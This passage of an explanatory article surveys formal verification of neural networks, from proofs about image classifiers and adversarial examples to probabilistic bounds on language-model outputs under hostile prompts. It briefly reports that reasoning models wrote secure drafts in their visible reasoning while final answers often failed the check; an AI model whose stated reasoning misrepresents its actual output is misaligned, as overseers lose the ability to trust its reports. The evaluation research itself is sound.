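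Failures are easier to transfer to the real world than proofs. Akinwande and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues (2026) in which failures found in a world model also occurred in real systems. When a verifier finds a counterexample, it returns a description of the scene as well as a picture, such as a car 20 metres from the obstacle with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon. An engineer can set up that scene in front of a real camera and check whether the network makes the same mistake.

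## Why is a proof over all possible images unrealistic?

Every photograph a camera can take is an array of pixel values, so a proof that covered all such arrays would apply to real cameras without any generator. Nobody has such a proof for a useful image classifier, and some of the obstacles are more serious than others. Some of the statements people would like to prove are false for any useful classifier, so no sound verifier can prove them. Others may well be true but would take too long to check. Theorems also show that small changes can fool any classifier, but only under assumptions that real pictures probably don't meet.

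### Statements that are false

The strongest statement to prove about an image classifier is that it labels every image correctly. One mistake refutes it, and developers usually know of many from misclassified test images. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) think it almost certainly infeasible to train a network that never misclassifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody has such a network, though there is no proof that one can't exist.

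Strict global robustness leaves out correctness and requires only that no small change alters the label, wherever in the space of images it occurs:

for all x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(N(x₁)) = class(N(x₂))

Girard-Satabin and colleagues give this definition and call it intractable to verify. If x₁ and x₂ range over all images, however, the answer is easy to find. The statement is false for every classifier that uses at least two labels, at every radius ε above zero:

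1. Take an image a with label A and an image b with a different label.
2. Choose a whole number k large enough that ‖b − a‖/k ≤ ε. For i = 0, 1, …, k, let xᵢ = a + (i/k)·(b − a). Each value in xᵢ lies between the corresponding values in a and b, so xᵢ is an image too.
3. Neighbouring images in this sequence are ‖b − a‖/k apart, which is at most ε.
4. The sequence starts at a, which has label A, and ends at b, which doesn't. Let xⱼ be the first image in it whose label isn't A. Then xⱼ₋₁ has label A, xⱼ has another label, and they are at most ε apart. They are a counterexample.

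The proof also gives a quick way to find a counterexample. No two images are more than 1 apart in L∞ distance, so 32 steps are enough for a radius of 8/255. A program can classify the image in the middle of the sequence, keep the half that starts with label A and ends with another label, and repeat. After classifying a and b, this takes only five runs of the network. For stored images, whose values are whole brightness levels, the program can move each value towards its target by up to 8 levels per step. The statement is true for stored images only if the radius is below one level, and then it is trivially true because no two different stored images are that close.

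The statement also fails if we restrict it to realistic images. The images in the middle of the sequence are double exposures, which a camera rarely produces, but realistic images can form such a sequence too. If a pedestrian stands still while fog thickens until the picture is plain grey, each picture can differ from the previous one by as little as we like. A network that reports the pedestrian at the start and not at the end has to change its answer somewhere in between, and so does a person. This change isn't a fault in the network, so the requirement is wrong.

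### How many images local proofs cover

Even if local robustness holds around many images, proving it around one image after another cannot realistically cover all possible images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible pictures. If each value may change by up to 8 levels up or down, it has at most 17 possibilities. One local proof therefore covers at most 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, pictures, which is a share of about 10⁻³⁶¹⁸. A billion such proofs would cover a share of at most about 10⁻³⁶⁰⁹.

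The share of the input space that one proof covers depends far more on the number of values than on the radius. If an input had only five values of 256 levels each, a proof with the same radius of 8 levels would cover up to one part in 770,000 of the space, and about a million proofs would cover all of it. MNIST digits have 784 values. The usual radius of 0.3 lets each value move through as much as 60% of its range, but one proof still covers at most 10⁻¹⁷⁵ of the space.

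These figures make local proofs look worse than they are. Nearly all of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ arrays are noise, and nobody needs a guarantee about them. The relevant figure is the share of *meaningful* images that the proofs cover, which nobody can calculate without defining a meaningful image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain that developers use a test set as a substitute. This helps them compare networks, but it guarantees nothing about images that the proofs don't cover.

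The share appears to be small for handwritten digits. The same researchers calculated the L∞ distance from each MNIST test digit to its nearest neighbour in the test set, and the closest pair was 0.33 apart. Proving robustness at a radius of 0.3 around 9,999 of the 10,000 test digits would therefore prove nothing about the last one. If new digits resemble the test digits, hardly any will fall inside a region that a proof covers. Photographs vary more than digits, and proofs for them usually use much smaller radii, so a developer who wants a guarantee for a new photograph will almost always need a new proof.

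### Why the cost grows with the number of inputs

A verifier could instead use the whole space of images as the precondition, allowing each pixel value to be anything between 0 and 1. This is possible for properties that make sense on all arrays, such as a rule about nearly black pictures, but verification would take a long time.

Verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means that a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample of suitable form, and that a fast method for finding counterexamples would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit this result to Katz and colleagues, who published it with Reluplex. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and simple specifications.

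The original argument also had a gap, which the expanded article, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), closes. A counterexample consists of real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits, so it isn't obvious that a program can write one down. One remedy is to propose which ReLUs are active instead of an input. This leaves a system of linear inequalities, and if such a system has a solution, it has one of limited length.

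To show hardness, researchers translate a known hard problem into a question about a network. In *3-SAT*, the task is to set n variables to true or false so that a list of clauses all hold. Each clause names three variables, some perhaps negated, and holds if at least one of its three parts is true. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a translation that uses four ReLUs per clause. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", they compute

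c(x) = ⅔·[ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½) + ReLU(x₃ − ½)] − ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − ⅓)

where 1 means true and 0 means false. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. If t of the three inputs are 1 and the others 0, the first part equals t/3. The last ReLU subtracts (t − 1)/3 when t is at least 1, and nothing when t is 0. So c is ⅓ if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The network adds up these values for all m clauses. Its inputs can also take fractional values, but Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The largest possible output is therefore m/3 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. If a verifier tries to prove that the output never exceeds m/3 − 1/6, a counterexample shows that some assignment satisfies every clause, and a proof shows that none does.

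The network has one input per variable. Trying every assignment takes 32 attempts for five variables and about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072. Halving the range of every input produces the same number of boxes. Cleverer methods avoid most of the attempts on many problems, but no known method does so on all of them.

#### Noise and input dimension

Soltanalian shows that no sound and complete verifier is fast on average for every starting network, even if every weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The result assumes that randomised programs can't solve all NP problems quickly. If that holds, the hard cases don't all depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which real networks don't have and which noise would remove. Noise does help the simplex method, which is slow on specially built problems but fast on average once noise disturbs them.

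The proof uses sets of clauses for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. In these cases, the network's largest output lies at least m/60 above or below a threshold, and the combined noise in all the weights changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). The result concerns the worst starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

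Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how the time needed for verification depends on the number of inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. A simple complete verification method checks these regions one by one. A network with a single hidden layer of 300 ReLUs has at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions if it has five inputs, but it can have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, if it has 300 inputs or more.

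Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method exists in which the dimension d affects the running time only by a constant factor, so doubling the size of the network can't multiply the time by the same amount for every d. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, going through the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, and the exponent has to grow with d. Some of these questions are NP-hard even for networks with a single input and many layers.

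None of these results rules out a quick proof for a particular image network. Verifiers settle many local robustness problems with thousands of inputs, because the input to most ReLUs keeps the same sign throughout a small region. This advantage largely disappears over the whole space of images, where nearly every useful ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input changes sign. A ReLU whose input never changes sign there adds only a linear function or nothing, so the network could do without it.

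### How far verifiers had got by 2026

Webb and colleagues wrote in 2018 that exact verifiers did not scale to common image classifiers with a few hundred inputs. That limit has since risen considerably. In the 2025 competition, the image classifier VGGNet16 had about 150,000 inputs, and Kaulen and colleagues list another benchmark, named after Collins Aerospace, with 1.2 million inputs and 1.8 million weights. These sizes describe the problems the competition set and don't show that any tool could solve all of them. In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin reported a complete proof for a problem on a large CIFAR-100 network, with the weights split between two graphics cards.

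Proofs over wide ranges of every input exist mainly for small networks with few inputs, like those of ACAS Xu. The number of weights is a poor guide to what a proof covers. One competition benchmark has networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. The image problems have many more inputs, but their preconditions keep every pixel close to its value in one photograph. To prove global robustness, a verifier must compare two inputs that can both lie anywhere in the input space, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say that such verifiers can't handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

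Webb and colleagues argue that full verification is often unnecessary as well as unrealistic, because most applications tolerate some risk. They instead estimate the probability that a random input breaks the property. Simple sampling doesn't work for very rare failures, because if one input in 10¹² fails, a million samples will almost certainly contain no failure.

Their method, *adaptive multi-level splitting*, estimates the probability of failure in stages. It needs a number s(x) that rises as an input x gets closer to breaking the property and reaches 0 when the input breaks it. For a classifier, s can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The program draws some inputs and keeps the 10% with the highest s. It copies these inputs, changes the copies at random without letting s fall below the lowest value it kept, and again keeps the top 10%. If twelve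 such stages lead to failures, the estimated probability is (1/10)¹², or one in a trillion. The program also returns the failing inputs it found.

If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the program stops and reports zero, which is a statistical conclusion, not a proof. The method also needs a probability distribution over inputs. Webb and colleagues can sample uniformly from the permitted changes to one photograph, but nobody has a distribution for all realistic images. Sampling uniformly from all possible pixel arrays would measure how the network treats random noise.

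### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

An *adversarial example* is an image that is within a small distance of a correctly classified image but receives a different label. If every classifier had adversarial examples close to nearly every image, local proofs would fail nearly everywhere, no matter how fast verifiers became. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a statement of this kind under certain assumptions.

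Take a classifier that assigns a label to every array, and a class whose label it gives to at most half of the space. Let U be the highest density of that class's pictures anywhere in the space, where 1 is the density of pictures spread evenly over all arrays. Then a random picture of the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

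1 − U·exp(−2π·ε²)/(2π·ε)

In a space with many dimensions, if a region fills half of the space, almost every point is within a short distance of it. The images with other labels fill at least half of the space, so almost every point is close to one of them.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%. A distance of 1 is short, since two random arrays with 3,072 values are typically about 23 apart. But U = 1 means that the pictures of the class are random noise. If they are instead spread evenly over a region half as wide as the space in every coordinate, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 18.4, which is enough to change every value by a third of its range. Real pictures probably occupy an even smaller region, since neighbouring pixels are similar.

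The same formula holds for L∞ distance, but at a radius of 8/255 it gives no guarantee even for U = 1. Adversarial examples are also not inevitable in every case. For 94% of MNIST test digits, a verifier has proved that one particular network has no adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.3.

Shafahi and colleagues show that having many pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. If every pixel of a digit becomes a b by b block of identical pixels, the L2 distances between images grow by a factor of b, and so does the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier. In experiments, they compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Classifiers for the photographs were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U. They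 call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the distance measure.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, object that such theorems can be too general for natural data, and point out that people are quite robust at visual tasks. They prove that whether a robust classifier exists depends on how much the data concentrate in small volumes of the space. Shafahi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They suggest that if images lie on a surface with no volume, one can thicken it with a little noise and then apply the theorem. But the thickened layer still has a tiny volume in 3,072 dimensions, so U stays enormous and the guaranteed radius stays large.

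Other theorems concern networks rather than data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of convolutional network with random weights. This may help explain why untrained networks are fragile, but training can change the weights, so the result may not apply to trained networks.

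### Declining to answer near a boundary

One assumption in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is under a developer's control. They mention that a classifier could escape the theorem by answering "don't know" on part of the space. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turn this into a property that a useful network can satisfy at every input. They add a label ⊥, which means that the network declines to answer, and require

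for all x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ the labels are equal, or at least one of them is ⊥

The step-by-step argument no longer produces a counterexample, because the network outputs ⊥ along a stretch of the path from an image with label A to one with label B, and that stretch is too wide to cross in one step.

Such a network can use Lipschitz constants, as in the certificates described earlier, but with a separate constant Kᵢ for each score yᵢ. If j is the class with the highest score, the network calculates one more score for a chosen radius r:

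y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·r)

It answers j only if yⱼ is higher than y⊥, which guarantees that no change of length up to r alters the original network's answer.

Setting r = ε/2 gives global robustness at ε. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart and both receive a label other than ⊥. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each. The original network therefore gives this point the same label as both x₁ and x₂, so those two labels are equal.

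The three-coordinate linear classifier from earlier illustrates this construction. Its margin changes by at most 0.612 per unit of L2 distance, so for ε = 0.2 it should decline whenever the margin is between −0.061 and 0.061. This leaves a strip 0.2 wide between the images labelled A and those labelled B. The grey image with every coordinate at 0.5 has a margin of 0.2, so it still receives label A.

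The property follows from the constants Kᵢ, so a verifier doesn't have to search for counterexamples. It holds for all 10⁷³⁹⁸ small colour pictures, including those that look like static. But the constants have to be small, or the network will rarely give an answer. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues multiplied the layers' constants and got a bound above ten million, with which the network would have declined almost every input. They therefore included ⊥ in training as an answer that is never correct, which reduced the bound to about 16.

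The table shows their results. A picture is certified if the network classifies it correctly without declining when r is the radius in the second column.

| Pictures | L2 radius | Correct if the network never declines | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

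Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds. A single constant for the entire space can be as effective as a separate constant for the surroundings of each picture. Leino and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of pictures a classifier can certify with local constants, another function gives the same labels and certifies them all with one global constant. Training may not find that function, but later networks have come closer to it. LipNeXt, which also limits how quickly its scores can change, could use the same rule for declining to classify an image.

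The guarantee is much weaker than correctness. A network that always answers "don't know" satisfies it, and so does one that confidently labels static as a ship, provided it does so consistently. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that an attacker could alter images so that the network answers "don't know". This may be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a self-driving car must still either brake or keep going when it gets no answer.

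### Confidence and limited differences

A network can also keep its usual labels while the specification ignores the inputs on which it is unsure. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) develops this approach. Most classifiers turn their scores into shares that add up to 1, and the highest share serves as the network's confidence. With a threshold κ, the requirement is

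for all x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε and confidence(x₁) > κ ⟹ class(N(x₁)) = class(N(x₂))

At a boundary the two highest shares are equal, so neither can exceed 0.5. A κ of 0.5 therefore excludes the boundary, and a higher κ also excludes a zone around it.

For the linear classifier, a change of length 0.2 moves the margin m by at most 0.122. With two classes, the usual formula for confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|m|)), which gives 0.531 at that margin, so the property holds for ε = 0.2 and κ = 0.531. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 100, every label stays the same, but the confidence at distance 0.2 from the boundary rises to 0.999995 and the property fails for κ = 0.531. A threshold is meaningful only for a network whose confidence has some known relation to how often it is right.

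To check a property that relates two inputs, such as monotonicity, verifiers usually process two copies of the network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) describes a general way to do this with existing tools. One small hand-built network produces the permitted combinations of inputs, the copies of the network under test process them, and a second hand-built network calculates whether the outputs satisfy the requirement. Two notions of global robustness, Lipschitz continuity, monotonicity and a form of fairness can all be expressed this way.

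A controller that outputs a number, such as a braking force, has no labels and therefore no boundary at which they switch. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define global robustness for such an output as

for all x₁, x₂ in Ω: ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ |N(x₁) − N(x₂)| ≤ δ

where Ω is a box of permitted inputs. Over many small steps the output may change a great deal, but each step changes it by at most δ. The same definition works for a single score of a classifier.

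The verifier SABRE tracks the difference between the two copies at each ReLU. Let Δ be the ReLU's input in the first copy minus its input in the second. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or widens the gap between them, so the difference between its outputs lies between 0 and Δ, whether Δ is positive or negative. When the sign of Δ is unknown, the verifier has to use looser bounds that allow for both cases. SABRE therefore splits the problem by the sign of Δ, while earlier methods split on whether a ReLU is active in one of the copies.

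Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems with networks for ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems than methods that split individual ReLUs, and solved them faster. SABRE is sound but not complete. Even when the sign of every difference is known, it can only bound the output difference at each ReLU within a range, so some true properties remain unproved however often it splits.

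## What can be specified for text and language models?

A network receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so the smallest possible change to the sequence swaps, adds or removes a whole token. This can reverse the meaning, as when "the scan shows a tumour" becomes "the scan shows no tumour".

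The number of texts of any given length is finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of 20 tokens. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10⁷⁷ years. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and nobody has a formula that picks out the meaningful ones.

To specify local robustness, engineers must define which inputs count as nearby. For text, they either list words that may replace each other or measure distances between vectors that represent words and sentences.

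### Lists of permitted substitutions

Suppose a text consists of the words w₁ to wₙ. For each word wᵢ, the engineer supplies a set S(wᵢ) that contains the word itself and its permitted replacements. The requirement is

for all w′₁ ∈ S(w₁), …, w′ₙ ∈ S(wₙ): class(N(w′₁ … w′ₙ)) = class(N(w₁ … wₙ))

If every word has six options, a ten-word sentence has about 60 million versions, and a program can try them all on a small network. A 100-word film review has more than 10⁷⁷. To avoid trying them one by one, a verifier encloses the vectors that represent each word's options in a box and follows the boxes through the network with interval arithmetic. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods of this kind, beginning with work by Jia and colleagues in 2019. A successful proof covers every permitted version of the text, but a proof can fail even if every real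 substitution is harmless, because the boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word.

The engineer doesn't have to define "positive review" for this, but must judge which replacements leave the label unchanged. That judgment is hard because it depends on context. "Great" can replace "fine" in "a fine film" but not in "a fine of 50 euros". Casadio and colleagues mention that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another.

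Whether a change to a sentence preserves its label also depends on the task. For a classifier that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, adding "not" to "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" is harmless, since the user still wants to know the same thing. Negation was left out for a second classifier, which recognises medical questions, because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the correct label uncertain.

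Some requirements on text don't need a list of synonyms. In 2020, Welbl and colleagues verified that a network doesn't become more confident in its answer when someone deletes words from the text. The requirement covers all 2ⁿ ways to choose which words to delete from a text of n words. Like the monotonicity requirements for worn aircraft parts, it compares outputs with each other, so nobody has to know the right answer.

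In the work that Casadio and colleagues survey, non-probabilistic proofs cover networks with at most about a million weights. By 2023, versions of randomized smoothing for text had reached networks with about a billion weights, but their certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

### Balls that may contain no sentence

An *embedding* is a function E that turns a word or a whole sentence into a vector, ideally so that similar meanings give nearby vectors. Casadio and colleagues used existing transformers to embed sentences, and trained small classifiers with about 10,000 weights on the results. A verifier can then work with the classifier N alone and prove local robustness around a sentence s:

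for all v: ‖v − E(s)‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(N(v)) = class(N(E(s)))

For a text network, nearly every v in the permitted range is a vector that no text produces, whereas for an image network every such v is at least an array that a screen could display. If the vectors have 300 coordinates and we divide the range of each into ten parts, there are 10³⁰⁰ cells, and the 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens can occupy at most one cell in 10²⁰⁶. Real sentences cluster, so a ball around one is more likely to contain another than this fraction implies, but how much more likely has to be measured.

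Verification researchers call this mismatch between vectors and texts the *embedding gap*. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it for any program that embeds an object as a vector, runs a network on it, and translates the output back into something the program can use. If the object is a speed, the embedding may only rescale it, which is easy to undo. Sentence embeddings have no such simple inverse, so it is hard to tell which sentences a region contains.

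Casadio and colleagues measured the gap on two collections of English text. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 queries, half of which ask or may be asking whether the user is talking to a machine. They chose it because new laws require chatbots to disclose this. The other collection has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 non-medical ones. For each set of regions, they calculated two shares:

- *verifiability*, the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof
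- *generalisability*, the share of embedded rewordings of the original sentences that fall inside the regions

Shrinking the balls raised verifiability and lowered generalisability. In the extreme case, a verifier proves every region, but no region contains a sentence outside the original collection, so a developer learns no more about real text than by running the classifier once on each original sentence.

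They got better results by building regions from rewordings. They altered each sentence with typing errors, word changes and paraphrases from language models, embedded all the versions, and enclosed them in a box. To see why the shape matters, suppose in two dimensions that a sentence lies at (0, 0) and its rewordings at (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 0.9). A square centred on the original must be 2 wide to include both, so its area is 4. The smallest upright box around the three points has an area of 0.9, and a box turned 45 degrees to follow the points has an area of 0.19. Such boxes improved both verifiability and generalisability, partly through their size and partly through their shape.

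A region that contains real sentences can include some whose meaning differs from the original's. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a message from a user who likes chatting to humans and wants to know whether the chatbot is one. One rephrasing asks only whether the chatbot enjoys conversation. If the region includes this version, a correct proof guarantees that it gets the wrong label, as happened with some handwritten digits.

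The proof also covers only what the classifier does with a vector. It leaves out the embedding network, which is by far the larger of the two, so it doesn't guarantee which vector a new sentence will produce.

### Outputs that a program can check

A classifier has a few possible outputs, but a language model produces text. For each prompt, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a specification usually has to concern the probability of an acceptable answer.

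Some postconditions on the answer are easy to write. A program can check that an answer follows the published grammar of JSON, a common data-exchange format, or that it contains no string from a given list. As with barcodes, these properties can be specified exactly because people defined them exactly.

Such checks cover only part of what users care about. The answer `{"dose_mg": 5000}` is valid JSON even if that dose would kill the patient. A list of forbidden words can flag a refusal that contains a listed word and miss a dangerous answer that contains none.

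Nobody can write a program that correctly decides, for every answer, whether it is true. A program can check a multiplication, but one that could check the answer to every yes-or-no question could also answer all those questions correctly, so the circularity argument applies again. Harmlessness has the further difficulty that it can depend on who is asking and why. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Evaluators choose a program as a stand-in, and any guarantee covers only what that program checks.

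Developers can often ensure that a model's output follows a grammar without proving anything about the network. At each step, a program can remove every token that cannot lead to a valid answer and sample from the rest. Every finished answer is then valid whatever the weights are, although the length limit may cut an answer short. Wadhwa and colleagues object that this offers no protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without this program.

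### Bounding the probability of an acceptable answer

Let Φ(y) mean that answer y passes the check. The model's probability μ(y) of producing y is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The quantity of interest is

P = Σ μ(y), over all finished answers y for which Φ(y) holds

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of up to 128 tokens, this sum has more than 10⁶⁰¹ possible terms. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, computes bounds on P by exploring the most probable beginnings of answers first.

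Suppose a prompt asks for a number, and the check accepts only digits. The model's first run gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.3 to "four" and 0.1 to everything else. At this point P, the probability that the finished answer passes, could be anything from 0 to 1. The second run, after "4", gives the end marker a probability of 0.9. The finished answer "4" passes and has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so P is at least 0.54. The third run, after "four", gives the end marker a probability of 0.8. The finished answer "four" fails and has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so P is at most 0.76. The gap of 0.22 between these bounds is the total probability of all unexplored answers, and further runs can only narrow it.

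These bounds are sound for the given prompt and involve no statistical confidence level. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other exploration order resolves every answer above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

The tests covered five models with published weights, from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. One task used 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, and the model could be run at most 2,500 times per prompt. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an answer that passes, next to the bounds from a method that draws whole answers at random and adds up their probabilities.

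| Model | BEAVER | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 0.654 to 0.997 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 0.020 to 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 0.002 to 0.977 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 0.552 to 0.996 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 0.011 to 0.972 |

The comparison slightly favors BEAVER, because the random method stops as soon as it can classify a prompt as risky or safe. The low figures for three of the models come from deliberately hostile prompts and don't describe ordinary use. The check is a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, which is itself a neural network, so this postcondition has the weaknesses of any definition by a second network.

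Bounds 0.2 to 0.4 apart are wide, but they can settle some practical questions. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if an acceptable answer has a probability below 0.9. In one task, they checked program code completed by the models for known insecure patterns. Depending on the model, BEAVER proved 97 to 155 of 300 prompts risky and 19 to 59 safe, and left 120 to 161 undecided. A prompt took about two minutes. Longer answers take more time because the number of probable beginnings grows, and a few paragraphs of text are probably too long for the method for now.

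Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, look for very rare violations instead. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless answers, then explore partial answers whose activations point towards the harmful ones. This guidance can be wrong, but the bound stays sound because each violating answer they find adds its probability to the total. In most of their tests, they checked for a few listed strings in the model's answers to requests for dangerous or illegal help.

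The results are sound but loose. For Microsoft's Phi-4, with the model's probabilities unadjusted, the lower bound on the probability of a violation was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ordinary sampling with the same effort found no violation and gave an upper limit of about 0.28, at 95% confidence. For Llama 3.2 3B and a similar request, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper limit from sampling was about 0.05. A lower bound of this kind proves that the model can break the rule, but not that it rarely does. In a revised version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues report that, with equal effort, the method of Nazeri and colleagues proves fewer prompts risky than BEAVER does, and proves none safe.

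Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt. To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew a random sample from a large collection of hostile prompts and applied BEAVER to each one. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model tested, at least 42% of the prompts in a privacy task lead to a leaked email address more than one time in ten. This conclusion is statistical and depends on an assembled collection of prompts, and nobody has a comparable collection of everything that users might type.

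### Transformers that find the largest number

A full specification is available when the task has a simple definition. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest:

N(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄) = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄), for all 64⁴ inputs

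Each network has about 16.8 million possible inputs but only about 8,300 weights. The 151 trained networks answered correctly on an average of 99.92% of inputs, so at least some violate the full specification. Gross and colleagues therefore proved lower bounds on accuracy over all inputs.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the networks operate, which is called *mechanistic interpretability*. A transformer's attention layer forms a weighted average of information from the tokens it reads. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. If the two largest numbers are 31 and 30 and the others are much smaller, 31 gets about 77% of the weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

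| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| check only simplified inputs | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| also bound parts of the network separately | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on the averaging. To cover the input (5, 9, 40, 12), it checks simplified inputs with the same largest number and the same last number, such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12). If the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original too. Running every input would take about four million times as much arithmetic. The difference would grow with longer lists, since ten numbers allow about 10¹⁸ inputs.

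The shortest of the three proofs loses so much accuracy because it must assume that small errors in separate parts of the network combine in the worst possible way, much as interval arithmetic does. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate. If so, understanding a network's main algorithm may not be enough for a short proof with a useful bound. The networks they studied also lack most of the layers of a real language model.

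In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) also combine proofs with the study of a network's inner workings, though for image networks. They look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives nearly the same output as the whole. The verifier runs the circuit and the network side by side and proves that their outputs differ by at most δ for every input near some chosen images. Circuits that researchers had selected by sampling failed this test even for tiny changes to the images. The property compares the circuit with the whole network, so it needs no definition of what an image shows. But it covers only inputs near the chosen images, whereas the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues cover every input that the task allows.

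### Proving a program that a network wrote

Many language models write program code, and a proof about the code is a different thing from a proof about the model. Suppose a model writes this function:

```
def largest(a, b, c, d):
    m = a
    if b > m: m = b
    if c > m: m = c
    if d > m: m = d
    return m
```

The function's specification requires the result to be one of the four inputs and at least as large as each. The proof takes a few lines, because after every step m is the largest number so far. It holds for all integers and would be equally valid if a person had written the function. For the same task, proving 95% accuracy for the trained transformers on numbers up to 63 took millions of operations.

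The proof does not cover the next program that the model writes. A corresponding proof about the model would have to show that, for every request in some set, it writes a program that does what the user requested. Nobody has the formula this would need, one that relates a request in English to the behaviour of a program. Also, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is secure, so the code check that Wadhwa and colleagues used looks for known patterns.

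Developers also can't rely on reading the model's reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using only ten prompts. In 22% of the cases for one model and 49% for the other, the reasoning contained a draft that passed the security check, but BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing it.

Developers can do without a formal statement about the model by requiring a proof for each program it writes and rejecting any program without one. Someone still has to check that the specification expresses what the user wanted. If the model also writes the specification, it might leave out a condition. For example, a list of zeros satisfies a sorting specification that requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same elements as the input.

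## Does it help to specify the whole system instead of the network?

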